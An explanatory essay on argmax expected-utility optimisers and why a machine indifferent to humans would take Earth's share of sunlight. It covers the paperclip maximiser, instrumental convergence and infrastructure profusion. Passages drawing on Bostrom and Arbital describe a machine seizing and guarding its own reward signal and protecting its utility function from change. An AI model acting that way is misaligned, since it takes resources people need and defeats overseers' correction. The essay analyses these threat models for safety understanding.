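# Why an argmax optimiser ignores the size of a utility difference, and what follows for its use of resources

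## What are utility, expected utility and argmax?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent gives each possible outcome a score, works out an average score for each option, and takes the option with the highest average. Economists and philosophers built the theory to study human choice. Since the 2000s, writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have also used it as a model of machines far more capable than people. Some of them argue from it that a powerful machine whose goals leave humans out would take the land, energy and materials that humans live on, even for a trivial gain.

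At first it seems odd that such a machine would not give up even a billionth of what it has to leave humans alone. A person would hardly notice the loss, and most of us would think badly of one who refused to bear it. The usual explanation is that the machine picks whichever option scores highest, however narrow the margin. Whether that explanation is any good depends on what the scores measure and where they come from.

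### Two routes to a station

A *plan* is a complete course of action that the agent can choose. An *outcome* is one way things may turn out if the agent follows a plan. A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. Most plans can lead to more than one outcome, so the agent also needs the probability of each outcome under each plan. The *expected utility* of a plan is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

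A traveller can walk to the station through a park or along a main road. She prefers walking through the park because the road is noisy and full of fumes, but on two days in ten the park's far gate is locked, so she has to turn back and misses her train. Roadworks on the main road make her miss it on one day in ten. She assigns a utility of 10 to catching the train after walking through the park, 9 to catching it after walking along the road, and 0 to missing it by either route.

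| Plan | Chance of catching the train | Utility if she catches it | Utility if she misses it | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 0.8 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.0 |
| Main road | 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.1 |

The road wins by a tenth of a point. *Argmax*, short for "argument of the maximum", is the operation that returns the option with the highest score, and not the score itself. The maximum of the two expected utilities is the number 8.1, while the argmax is the main road. An *optimiser* is an agent that chooses by argmax over expected utility:

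chosen plan = argmax over plans of E[U | plan]

Here U is the utility function, E is the expected (average) value, and the vertical bar means "given". E[U | plan] is the sum, over all outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability given the plan. If two plans tie for the highest expected utility, the optimiser may take either.

The spacing of the outcome utilities can affect which option has the highest expected utility. If the traveller disliked the road more and gave that outcome 8 instead of 9, the road's expected utility would fall to 7.2 and she would walk through the park, although she still ranked the three outcomes in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a similar example about carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. With one set of utilities, taking the umbrella has an expected utility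 of 5 and leaving it has 4. With another set that ranks the outcomes identically, taking it has 4 and leaving it has 4.4. So an optimiser takes account of how much better one outcome is than another when it averages over risks. It ignores the size of the difference only at the last step, when it compares the finished averages.

### Where the numbers come from

The figure of 9 for the road can be justified by using gambles to measure strength of preference, as Frank Ramsey did in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern did later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the method. We offer the traveller a choice between the middling outcome for certain (train caught, by road) and a gamble between the best outcome (train caught, through the park) and the worst (train missed). We then adjust the odds of the gamble until she no longer cares which she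 gets. If that happens when the gamble has a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome, the road outcome lies nine tenths of the way up from her worst outcome to her best, which is 9 on a scale from 0 to 10.

This procedure assumes that she judges gambles by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in 1944 that this assumption can be derived from four axioms about preferences over gambles, which they called lotteries.

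The first two axioms concern ordering. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that an agent that finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, also finds C at least as good as A. The common defence of transitivity is the "money pump", in which an agent that violates the axiom trades A for B and B for C, then pays to trade C for A. It then has A again but less money.

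The third axiom is continuity. If the agent ranks C above B and B above A, some mixture of C and A must be as good to it as B. Without this axiom, there might be no probability like the 90 per cent in the traveller's case. Some people reject continuity because they think no chance of winning $10 could justify any risk of death, but they would presumably accept the small risk of death in crossing a street to pick up a $10 note. The fourth axiom, independence, requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one leaves the preference between them unchanged. If the agent finds B at least as good as A, it must find "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is.

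Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. Their theorem takes the probabilities as given, as in a casino. In 1954 Leonard Savage extended the approach to agents that must supply probabilities from their own beliefs, as they usually must outside casinos. Whether every rational agent must obey such axioms is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility remains the prevailing theory but faces challenges from, among other things, aversion to risk and goods that are hard to compare.

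The theorem determines the utility function only up to a change of zero point and unit, like the change from Celsius to Fahrenheit. If we multiply all the traveller's utilities by 10 and add 30, they become 130, 120 and 30. The park now has an expected utility of 110 and the road 111. All her choices stay the same, including this one, but the gap in expected utility between the two plans has grown from 0.1 to 1.

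Unlike a billionth of the machine's resources, a billionth of its utility is not a definite quantity, because the fraction depends on where one puts the zero. In the traveller's case, the gap between the plans is about 1.2 per cent of the winning score on the first scale and 0.9 per cent on the second. The ratio between two gaps stays fixed, so on either scale the gap between the plans is one hundredth of the gap between her best and worst outcomes. One can therefore meaningfully call a gain small, as long as one names the other gain or loss it is being compared with.

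That other loss has to be the same agent's, because the theorem supplies no common scale for the utilities of two agents, and comparing them requires further assumptions. People who object that the machine would lose almost nothing while humans would lose everything are weighing one agent's loss against another's. They may well be right to do so, but their comparison enters the machine's calculation only if the machine's own utility function gives weight to what humans lose.

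The theorem shows that we *can* describe an agent with orderly preferences as maximising expected utility. Several philosophers have objected that this doesn't show the agent really has a utility function inside it, since other descriptions may fit the same preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. The theorem alone also doesn't imply that a machine will become an optimiser. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, raises this point against writers who move from "agents that violate the axioms can lose out" to "advanced AI will come to obey them".

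### Preference, pleasure and effort

Most decision theorists today use "utility" only to describe preference, so saying that A has more utility than B for an agent just means that the agent prefers A to B. The classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick used the word for pleasure or happiness, but a machine could have a utility function in the modern sense without feeling anything. Nor do the preferences have to be selfish. Someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on expensive dinners has a utility function that ranks the gift higher, and a machine could in principle have one that ranks human welfare above everything else. The puzzle, however, concerns a machine that is *indifferent to humans*, meaning that the value of its utility function does not depend on what happens to them.

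If an agent minds the effort an option takes, that effort is part of the outcome and has already lowered its utility. People are often right that a tiny gain is "not worth the trouble", but a gain in expected utility already takes the trouble into account. The traveller gave the road 9 instead of 10 because she dislikes the noise and fumes. If the road's expected utility is 8.1 and the park's is 8, she cannot dismiss the 0.1 lead because of the noise, since she would be counting the noise twice. If she had forgotten to include something, such as a steep hill, she should correct the road's utility. Lowering it from 9 to 8.8 would reduce the road's expected utility to 7.92, and she would choose the park.

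People often turn down small gains, usually because they would rather save time or effort. A rich man doesn't cross town to save a penny because he would rather have the hour. A machine might have no such preference for ease. Using energy and time would still matter to it, but only to the extent that it left less for the outcomes the machine ranks highly. A plan's expected utility already includes those losses, because a plan is a complete course of action.

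### The paperclip maximiser and the debate about AI

The best-known example of such a machine is the *paperclip maximiser*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a paper on superintelligence. He uses that term for an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. In his example, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the machine's goals, and its top goal becomes making paperclips. It then turns first the Earth and later growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

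One can take the machine's utility function to be the number of paperclips that ever exist. Humans do not appear in it. The machine ranks plans by expected paperclips, without hatred of people or greed in the human sense. If the best plan that spares humans yields even one expected paperclip fewer than another available plan, argmax will not return a plan that spares them. Bostrom's example is a thought experiment about goals, and he deliberately chose a trivial one. His later paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) adds machines that count grains of sand or calculate digits of pi. It also defends what he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so on his account a machine could be superb at making paperclips without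 ever doubting that they are worth making.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that very different final goals favour many of the same means, such as acquiring resources. For example, a machine could use more energy and more computers whether its goal was making paperclips, counting grains of sand or calculating digits of pi. The claim applies to most goals in most situations, but allows for exceptions.

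The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the idea its first extended treatment in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that systems with harmless-looking goals could behave harmfully unless people designed them carefully. His "drives" are tendencies that a system will show unless something explicitly counteracts them, and one of them is to acquire resources. In a conference talk on the same ideas, published as Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained why he thought utility functions would be needed. A machine that only plays chess may manage with a simple goal, but one that should play both chess and checkers needs some way of weighing one against the other to decide which to play now.

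Bostrom credited Omohundro's papers as pioneering but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. He remarked that people do not normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though doing so serves many of their goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tied the subject most directly to argmax. His page *Instrumental convergence* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, models a highly capable agent by the same formula as the one above, with "policy" in place of "plan". On this model, the agent needs no separate desire for resources and acquires them if and only if the plan with the highest expected utility involves acquiring them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, found the arguments of Omohundro and Bostrom "intuitively compelling" but "primarily philosophical", and set out to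 put them in mathematical form.

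## Why does the size of a difference not affect the choice?

Take an optimiser with only two plans, A and B. It chooses A if E[U | A] is greater than E[U | B]. Subtracting E[U | B] from both sides turns this into a condition on the difference between the two scores:

the optimiser chooses A over B exactly when E[U | A] − E[U | B] > 0

The optimiser chooses A if A's utility minus B's is positive, B if it is negative, and may choose either if it is zero. Only the sign of the difference affects the choice, so a lead of a millionth has the same effect as a lead of a million. Economists mostly take this for granted. Robson and Samuelson write in *The Evolution of Decision and Experienced Utilities* (2010) that utility differences in classical economic theory simply indicate which alternative the agent prefers, "with a small difference serving just as well as a large one".

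The resources a plan uses up don't appear in the proof, because they count only if they affect the utility of an outcome. Arbital gives the example of a machine whose goal is to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Suppose one plan has a 0.999 chance of success, and another raises the chance to 0.9999 by using up one more star. The second plan leads by only 0.0009, but the machine has no other use for the star, so it chooses the second plan.

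### Earth's share of the sunlight

Suppose, for example, that a machine can surround the Sun with a shell of solar collectors, often called a Dyson sphere. It could close the shell completely, or leave a gap so that sunlight still reached Earth. The second option would collect less light, and the difference would be the amount that escaped through the gap.

The Sun shines about equally in all directions. By the time its light has travelled a distance d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth, with radius R, intercepts as much of that light as a flat disc of area πR² would. Dividing the second area by the first gives Earth's share:

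πR² / (4πd²) = R² / (4d²)

Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, a little under half a billionth. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* to argue that superintelligences with no concern for humans would not leave Earth its sunlight.

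Suppose that the machine's utility is the fraction of the Sun's light that it collects, and that each plan is certain to work.

| Plan | Expected utility | Lead of the full shell |
|---|---|---|
| Full shell | 1 | – |
| Shell with a gap for Earth | 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| No shell | 0 | 1 |

The full shell's lead over no shell is more than two billion times its lead over the shell with a gap. Both leads are positive, so the machine builds the full shell. It would do the same if Earth had a hundredth of its actual radius and the gap let only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the light escape.

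### Changing the scores but not the choice

However many plans there are, the optimiser chooses one that no other plan outscores. It can find that plan by comparing two plans at a time, and each comparison depends only on the sign of the difference between their scores. The choice therefore depends only on the order of the plans' scores.

It follows that we can change the scores a great deal without changing the choice. A function f is *strictly increasing* if f(x) is greater than f(y) whenever x is greater than y. Apply such a function to the expected utility of every plan. If A scored higher than B before, it still does, by the definition of f. If the two had equal scores, they still have equal scores, because f gives the same result for the same number. Every comparison comes out as before, and so the same plan stays on top:

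argmax over plans of f(E[U | plan]) = argmax over plans of E[U | plan]

Cubing the scores of the three plans keeps them in the same order, because cubing is strictly increasing. The full shell stays at 1, no shell stays at 0, and the shell with a gap falls to about 1 − 13.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which triples the full shell's lead. Taking the thousandth root of each score instead would shrink the original lead to about 4.5 × 10⁻¹³, and the full shell would still win.

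Some functions that look harmless can change the choice. Squaring reverses the order of −3 and 2, which become 9 and 4. Rounding to nine decimal places never reverses an order, but it can make different scores equal, and here it would give both shells a score of exactly 1. The result also depends on the agent using argmax. It fails, for example, for softmax, a rule that picks better options with higher probability, where how much higher depends on the size of the difference.

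The Mohs scale of hardness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, gives one mineral a higher number than another if it can scratch the other and the other cannot scratch it. Talc has 1 and topaz has 8, but this does not mean topaz is eight times as hard. We could replace the numbers with any others in the same order and lose nothing. Such a scale is *ordinal*, and an optimiser uses the scores of its plans the same way when it makes its final choice.

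### Why the spacing of outcomes still matters

Only the order of the plans' final scores matters at the moment of choice, but the utilities of outcomes contain more information than their order, as the umbrella example showed.

Choices about money show the same thing. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning 20,000 ducats or nothing, while a pauper could not. Both men prefer more money to less, so they rank the possible results identically. But losing 9,000 ducats would be worse for the pauper, relative to the benefit of winning, than for the rich man.

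Risk has a similar effect on the machine's plans. Suppose that closing the last gap puts a strain on the structure, and that the full shell therefore has an extra one-in-a-billion chance of collapsing and leaving the machine with nothing. Its expected utility is now

(1 − 10⁻⁹) × 1 + 10⁻⁹ × 0 = 1 − 10⁻⁹

The shell with a gap still scores 1 − 0.45 × 10⁻⁹. This is higher by about half a billionth, so the machine chooses that shell and Earth keeps its sunlight, although the machine's utility function gives Earth no more weight than before.

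More generally, let p be the extra probability of losing everything. The machine chooses the full shell only if p is smaller than the fraction of light that the gap would let through. It will therefore accept an extra risk of total loss of up to about one in 2.2 billion to get Earth's share of the light. The threshold is so low because the light from the gap is worth very little compared with the light from the whole Sun, and the machine fully accounts for this before it compares the plans.

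Cubing helps to show where the size of a difference stops mattering. We can cube each plan's score after averaging, or cube each outcome's utility before averaging. The table gives each plan's distance below 1, in billionths, so the optimiser chooses the plan with the lower number.

| Plan | Original scores | Plan scores cubed | Outcome utilities cubed, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shell, with the extra risk | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
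| Shell with a gap for Earth | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Winner | Gap | Gap | Full shell |

Cubing the plan scores triples both distances, and the plan with the gap still scores higher. Cubing the outcome utilities leaves the best and worst outcomes at 1 and 0 but moves the middle outcome further from the best. The result is a different machine, for which the missing light counts three times as much relative to losing everything. It would accept an extra risk of up to about one in 740 million, so it takes the one-in-a-billion risk that the first machine refuses.

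The two calculations are easy to confuse because people loosely call the numbers in both "utilities". The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* avoids this confusion by treating the utilities of outcomes and the expected utilities of actions as different types of object.

The same distinction lies behind a long dispute in welfare economics. John Harsanyi used expected utility theory to defend utilitarianism, on which the overall good is the sum of everyone's well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the theory is merely ordinal. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2004) describes their view that any increasing transform of a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function represents the same preferences over lotteries equally well. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the transformed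 numbers still put sure outcomes in the right order, but averaging them no longer ranks lotteries correctly unless the transform only moves the zero and changes the unit.

A machine that maximised the cube of its expected utility would make the same choices as one that maximised expected utility, whatever either set of numbers measured. So we don't need to answer the economists' question here about whether the original numbers measure how well off people are.

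### What happens when plans tie

Strictly speaking, argmax returns the set of all plans with the highest score. Usually the set has one member, and the optimiser chooses it. If two plans tie, the set contains both, and the formula does not specify which one the optimiser chooses.

When two plans tie, something other than expected utility has to decide between them. A program might take the first plan on its list, or pick one at random. If the extra risk of the full shell exactly equalled the fraction of light lost through the gap, the two shells would tie and the machine could build either. With no extra risk, they would also tie if the machine needed only half of the Sun's light and attached no value to the rest. Taking Earth's light would then neither raise nor lower its expected utility, so maximising expected utility would not require it to leave the gap.

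A designer could add a rule that the machine must settle ties in favour of humans. This would not conflict with maximising expected utility, but it would take effect only when the scores were exactly equal. Any further consideration, such as a one-in-a-trillion difference in the two shells' reliability, would break the tie. That difference could also favour humans, if the shell with the gap were more reliable.

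The set that argmax returns can also be empty. Suppose an investment grows for ever and the agent, which never dies, must choose a day to cash it in. For every day there is a later day that pays more, so no plan is best. This cannot happen with a finite list of plans, because at least one of them must have a score that no other exceeds.

### "Not worth bothering with"

Sensible people often ignore small gains, usually because the trouble outweighs the gain, as it does for the rich man who won't cross town for a penny. In the discussion of *Risk aversion does not explain people's betting behaviours*, a commenter would turn down a coin toss that wins 55 cents or loses 50, for an average gain of two and a half cents, because the effort of thinking about the bet, looking for a catch and tossing the coin would outweigh that gain.

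If we value this trouble at ten cents, accepting the bet loses seven and a half cents on average, and refusing it loses nothing. The difference is negative, so an optimiser that put the same value on the trouble would refuse too. Now suppose someone offers a million of these tosses at once, with a computer to do the tossing and settle the account. The average gain is $25,000, for about the same amount of thought. Most people would refuse the single toss because of the trouble of attending to it, but they would take this offer if they trusted it, even though each toss is worth as little as before.

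A machine also uses time and energy to work out which of two plans is better, and if the plans are close, finding the answer may take more effort than it's worth. But the machine would compare that effort with the actual gain, and half a billionth of the Sun's output is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, thousands of times what humanity uses. The collectors that would fill the gap must also yield more than it takes to build them. If they take no more resources to build than the others and catch as much light, the machine has the same reason to build them as it had to build the rest.

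People may also overlook a small gain because they can't detect it. Robson and Samuelson include this in a model of how evolution might have shaped human utilities. They assume that utilities are chemical signals in the brain, which can be only so strong or so weak. This limit does no harm by itself, since better options can still have higher utilities however narrow the range. But they also assume that an agent can misjudge options whose utilities are very close, so it can count only on getting within some small margin of the best. Under both assumptions, evolution would favour utilities that rise steeply over the range where the agent usually has to choose, so that the differences there are large enough to notice.

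Steeper utilities would not help an agent that compares scores exactly when it chooses among sure outcomes, because stretching the scores doesn't change their order. They do help an agent that makes mistakes, as a real machine might. For example, a common computer number format keeps only about seven significant digits, so a machine using it would record the scores of both shells as 1. The machine could avoid this by scoring each plan on the light it loses, which would give scores of 0 and 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Otherwise, it would treat the two shells as tied, and whether Earth kept its sunlight would depend on how the machine broke ties.

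## When does a small gain lead to using every available resource?

An argmax optimiser chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, even if the next-best plan is only slightly worse. We can't infer how much energy, land or material it will use until we know which plans score highest. For example, an argmax optimiser that ranked an undisturbed Sun above everything else would not build a shell around it to collect its energy. To conclude that an optimiser will use every resource it can reach, we need a premise about how its expected utility depends on the resources its plans use.

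### One more joule

According to Arbital, a utility function implies using every joule of energy if, for every plan, another plan uses one more joule and has a higher expected utility. Arbital's examples include machines that make paperclips or diamonds, since each could make slightly more with slightly more energy.

When the supply is limited, the condition needs a small repair, because no plan can use one joule more than the whole supply. Call the supply S joules, and apply the condition only to plans that leave at least one joule unused:

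for every plan that uses at most S − 1 joules, some plan that uses one more joule has a higher expected utility

The best plan leaves less than one joule unused. If it left a joule or more, then by the condition some other plan would have a higher expected utility, so it would not be the best plan. Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ joules of sunlight every second, and if that light is part of the supply, the machine leaves too little for anyone to live on.

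The proof works for steps of any size. Suppose each paperclip takes 20,000 joules, so one more joule is not enough to make another. If plans improve only with every additional 20,000 joules, the best plan leaves less than 20,000 joules unused. A little more energy can also raise the expected number of clips by a tiny fraction of a clip, for example by making a breakdown in the factory slightly less likely.

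The proof also assumes that a best plan exists. If the supply is unlimited and every plan has a better one that uses one more joule, no plan is best, just as there was no best day to cash in the investment that grows for ever. The condition would then give no particular reason to expect the machine to take Earth's sunlight, since it could always find its next joule elsewhere. That would strengthen the argument that a machine would leave Earth alone because space is full of energy. But Arbital assumes that the supply is limited to the stars a machine could reach before they pass beyond the cosmological horizon. A plan that leaves Earth's share unused doesn't use all of that supply, however large it is.

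The condition doesn't require every use of a joule to be an improvement. A paperclip maximiser gains nothing by burning fuel pointlessly, and Arbital points out that it wouldn't necessarily tear apart a working paperclip factory for materials, at least until the factory had made all its clips. The condition can also hold for machines that care about humans. A machine that wanted a flourishing civilisation could use more energy to make that civilisation slightly larger or longer-lived. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, though, it could use sunlight by letting it fall on people.

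### A car to paint and a cauldron to fill

Making as many paperclips as possible is a goal without an end. One might expect a *satiable goal*, which the machine can fully achieve, to break the condition. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the example of a machine that has to paint one car pink. Its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car is worth nothing to it. But the machine cannot be sure that the first car will turn out pink, and its expected utility is

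1 × P(at least one pink car) + 0 × P(no pink car) = P(at least one pink car)

where P stands for probability. A plan with a 0.9999 chance of success therefore beats one with a 0.999 chance.

Painting more cars is one way to raise the chance that at least one is pink. Suppose each attempt independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. With n cars, the chance of at least one pink car is 1 − 0.001ⁿ, which is 0.999 for one car, 0.999999 for two and 0.999999999 for three. Every further car raises it, so the best plan paints as many cars as the supply allows. The upper bound is 1, which no plan reaches, so Arbital's statement that there is "still no upper bound" on the utility to be gained in such cases is not strictly correct.

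Real failures are not independent. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-million chance that the paint is a shade that doesn't count as pink, in which case every car fails. The chance of success is now (1 − 10⁻⁶) × (1 − 0.001ⁿ), which rises with each car the machine paints but always stays below 0.999999. After three cars, a fourth would add only about a billionth, while testing the paint could add up to a millionth, so a sensible plan would use the next joule for testing. Pursuing a satiable goal can therefore use a great deal of energy without producing many cars.

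The machine that would use up a star to keep its button pressed is similar. Arbital suggests that it would build fortresses around the button and store energy to maintain them and repair the button. Although the button takes up very little space, threats to it can come from anywhere.

*Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (Soares, 2017) makes the same argument using a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and the broom doesn't stop when the cauldron is full. Soares imagines Mickey as a programmer who writes a function that scores outcomes by whether the cauldron is full, a program that predicts the expected score of each action, and a search that outputs an action with a high expected score. The broom gets no extra points for extra buckets. But if it assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the cauldron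 being full and has resources to spare, it will look for ways to use them to make success more likely. It keeps fetching water because the cauldron might have a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

Soares finds two faults in this program, and both contribute to the flood. Mickey told the broom to maximise the expected score, and he left other things he cares about out of the score. Extra buckets carry no penalty only because the score ignores the damage they do. If the score had taken off even a hundredth for a wet floor, the broom would have had no reason to risk flooding the room for a gain of at most a thousandth.

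He calls the search "sorta-argmax" because it may not have time to evaluate every action. The proof about the last joule does not strictly apply to such a program. If it finds a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success and never finds one with a 0.99999 chance, it does not use the extra resources that the better plan would need. But this gives humans little security, since a longer search or a faster computer could find the better plan.

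### Infrastructure profusion

Bostrom calls this kind of failure *infrastructure profusion* in *Superintelligence* (2014). A machine turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for serving some goal, so humanity can't use them for anything we would value. John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, gives one of Bostrom's examples, a machine that has to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. An answer would do no harm, but the machine converts the solar system into computing hardware to find it.

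Bostrom also considers several ways of limiting the paperclip maximiser. Suppose its goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Even when it seems to have made them, it can't be certain, since it might have miscounted or its memory might be false. More paperclips would reduce the chance that it has fallen short, so it keeps making them. If the goal is exactly a million, an extra clip would spoil the result, so the machine stops making clips but keeps counting and inspecting them. It may also build ever more computers to check whether it has overlooked some way it could have failed. Accepting any number from 999,000 to 1,001,000 makes the target easier to hit, but the machine still can't be certain that it has hit it.

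Another of his examples is a machine that maximises a reward signal inside itself. It could seize control of the signal and fix it at its highest strength. Even then, it would gain from making the signal last longer and guarding it against interruption. An extra backup system would protect the signal a little more, and so would more computers to look for new threats.

These arguments assume both that some doubt always remains and that the machine can always reduce it by using more resources. The first assumption is hard to deny for a machine that reasons well about evidence. As Bostrom says, whether it has made its clips is a question of fact, and its evidence could be misleading. The second assumption doesn't follow from the first. If the machine has a one-in-a-trillion doubt about whether its whole world is an illusion, another recount may not reduce that doubt, and handling the clips again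 might damage one. The arguments work only if every plan that leaves energy unused can be improved in a way that outweighs such drawbacks. Bostrom writes only that the machine would "quite possibly" always expect more from continuing than from stopping. Danaher is unsure what to make of the argument, because it is hard to say how seriously to take such far-fetched possibilities when the machine is far more capable than we are.

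### What the last half-billionth is worth

A bounded utility function never exceeds some ceiling. A ceiling alone doesn't make a machine stop, as the pink car shows, but it can make the last gains extremely small. To see how small, let x be the fraction of the available resources the machine uses, and suppose every plan is certain to work. If the machine spares Earth's sunlight, x is 1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ instead of 1.

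If utility is x itself, the last bit of resources adds 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If utility is the natural logarithm of x, a machine gains less from a given addition the more it already has. The last bit still adds −ln(1 − 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰), which is also about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, because the logarithm has a slope of 1 at x = 1.

A much flatter function is 1 − e^(−20x), which approaches a ceiling of 1. Half of the resources already give a utility of about 0.99995. The gain from the last bit is

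e^(−20) × (e^(20 × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰) − 1) ≈ 20 × 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × e^(−20) ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷

All three gains are positive, so all three machines take Earth's light if doing so carries no loss or risk that the function leaves out. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so we learn little by comparing the three gains directly. We can instead compare each gain with the utility the same machine would lose if it lost half its resources. The final column gives the largest extra risk of that loss each machine would accept to get Earth's light.

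| Utility function | Gain from the second half of the resources | Gain from the last 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Largest extra risk of losing half |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.1 billion |
| ln x | 0.69 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| 1 − e^(−20x) | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 1 in 2.4 trillion |

When the value of extra resources falls steeply, a smaller competing consideration is therefore enough to stop a machine from using them. If leaving the gap open made the structure safer by one part in a trillion, the machine in the last row would leave it open, while the other two would close it. But a safety difference that small could equally favour closing the gap.

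A gain of 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to measure accurately when the scores are close to 1. The usual format, double precision, keeps about sixteen significant digits, and the numbers it can store just below 1 are about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ apart, six times the gain. The computer rounds each score to the nearest number it can store, so it will usually, but not always, treat two scores this close as equal. With 20 in the exponent, the two scores happen to fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, and the computer records a gain six times as large as the real one. With 21, both plans get exactly the same score. With 100, every plan that uses more than about 38 per cent of the resources scores exactly 1.

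The same limit applies to the pink car. With five cars, the chance of success is 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, which double precision can distinguish from 1. With six, it is 1 − 10⁻¹⁸, which the computer stores as 1, so the machine calculates no gain from a seventh car.

When plans tie in this way, the program's tie-breaking rule decides whether Earth keeps its sunlight, so the tie itself does not favour sparing anyone. Such a tie is also easy to remove. Double precision can store numbers as small as about 10⁻³⁰⁸, so a program that recorded each plan's chance of failure instead of its chance of success could keep distinguishing plans until it had painted about a hundred cars.

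### Goals with many parts

*Can the AI be satisfied*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that a single open-ended preference would keep a machine wanting more, even if most of its preferences were easy to satisfy. A person, for example, needs only so much oxygen, but she may also want to make the world better. There is always more to do toward that goal, so she never reaches a point where all her preferences are satisfied.

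Suppose a machine gets one unit of utility from running a single power station and a further billionth of a unit for each paperclip it makes. Once the station is running, the machine can gain more utility only by making paperclips, so it puts all its remaining resources into them. It would do the same if each paperclip were worth a thousand times less, because it would still have no other use for the resources.

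This reasoning assumes that the machine's other preferences don't count against taking the resources. If the machine also lost a unit of utility when Earth went dark, it would need a billion extra paperclips to make up for it. The page's argument shows that one insatiable preference can determine how the machine uses any resources its other preferences leave free, but those preferences may still rule out some ways of satisfying it. Yudkowsky thinks training is likely to give a machine at least one insatiable preference, because a utility function that covers the whole world is simpler than one with added limits on space, time and effort.

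### Where the condition fails

The condition fails if a machine can reach its maximum utility with certainty. This is trivially possible if its utility function gives every outcome the same number, since all plans then tie. Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025) quotes the economist's argument that a machine could bring about something similar by rewriting its own utility function. It could give itself a "bliss point", at which nothing would raise its utility further, and would then have no use for endless water, energy or land. This violates *local nonsatiation*, the assumption that some slight change would always leave an agent better off by its own standards. Smith thinks humans are moving the same way, since people in richer societies have shifted their spending from goods to services.

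An optimiser that had rewritten itself so that nothing could make it better or worse off would have no reason to take anything, but it would use its current utility function to decide whether to make that change. If a paperclip maximiser made itself content with what it had, fewer paperclips would exist, so it would rate this plan poorly. Arbital lists protecting one's utility function from change among the strategies that would serve most goals. Smith's argument is stronger for a machine that values an internal signal, but such a machine would have a reason to protect the signal, as Bostrom's example shows.

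A penalty on impact can also stop a machine. Suppose the machine that paints cars loses 0.00001 of utility for each car it paints. Painting a second car raises the machine's chance of success by about 0.001, which outweighs the penalty. Painting a third raises it by only about 0.000001, which is less than the penalty, so the best plan is to paint two cars.

The same penalty would not stop a machine that gained a full unit of utility for every pink car, since each car would still add far more utility than the penalty subtracted. For this reason, Arbital makes an exception only for machines that have both an impact penalty and goals they can satisfy within bounded regions of space and time and with bounded effort. Even then, the machine would try as hard as it could to make its impact small, and this search might exploit a flaw in how its designers measured impact. If they counted only changes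 on the factory floor, for instance, the machine could change anything outside the factory without penalty.

Deadlines also help limit resource use. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary for a reading group on Bostrom's book, notes that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil make investing in infrastructure less worthwhile. If the car has to be pink at noon today, a machine can use only what it can reach and put to work by noon. Checking the car afterwards would not raise the machine's expected utility, because nothing it does after noon can change the car's colour at noon. Bostrom's machine keeps recounting its paperclips partly because it has no deadline, so it can still correct any mistake it finds.

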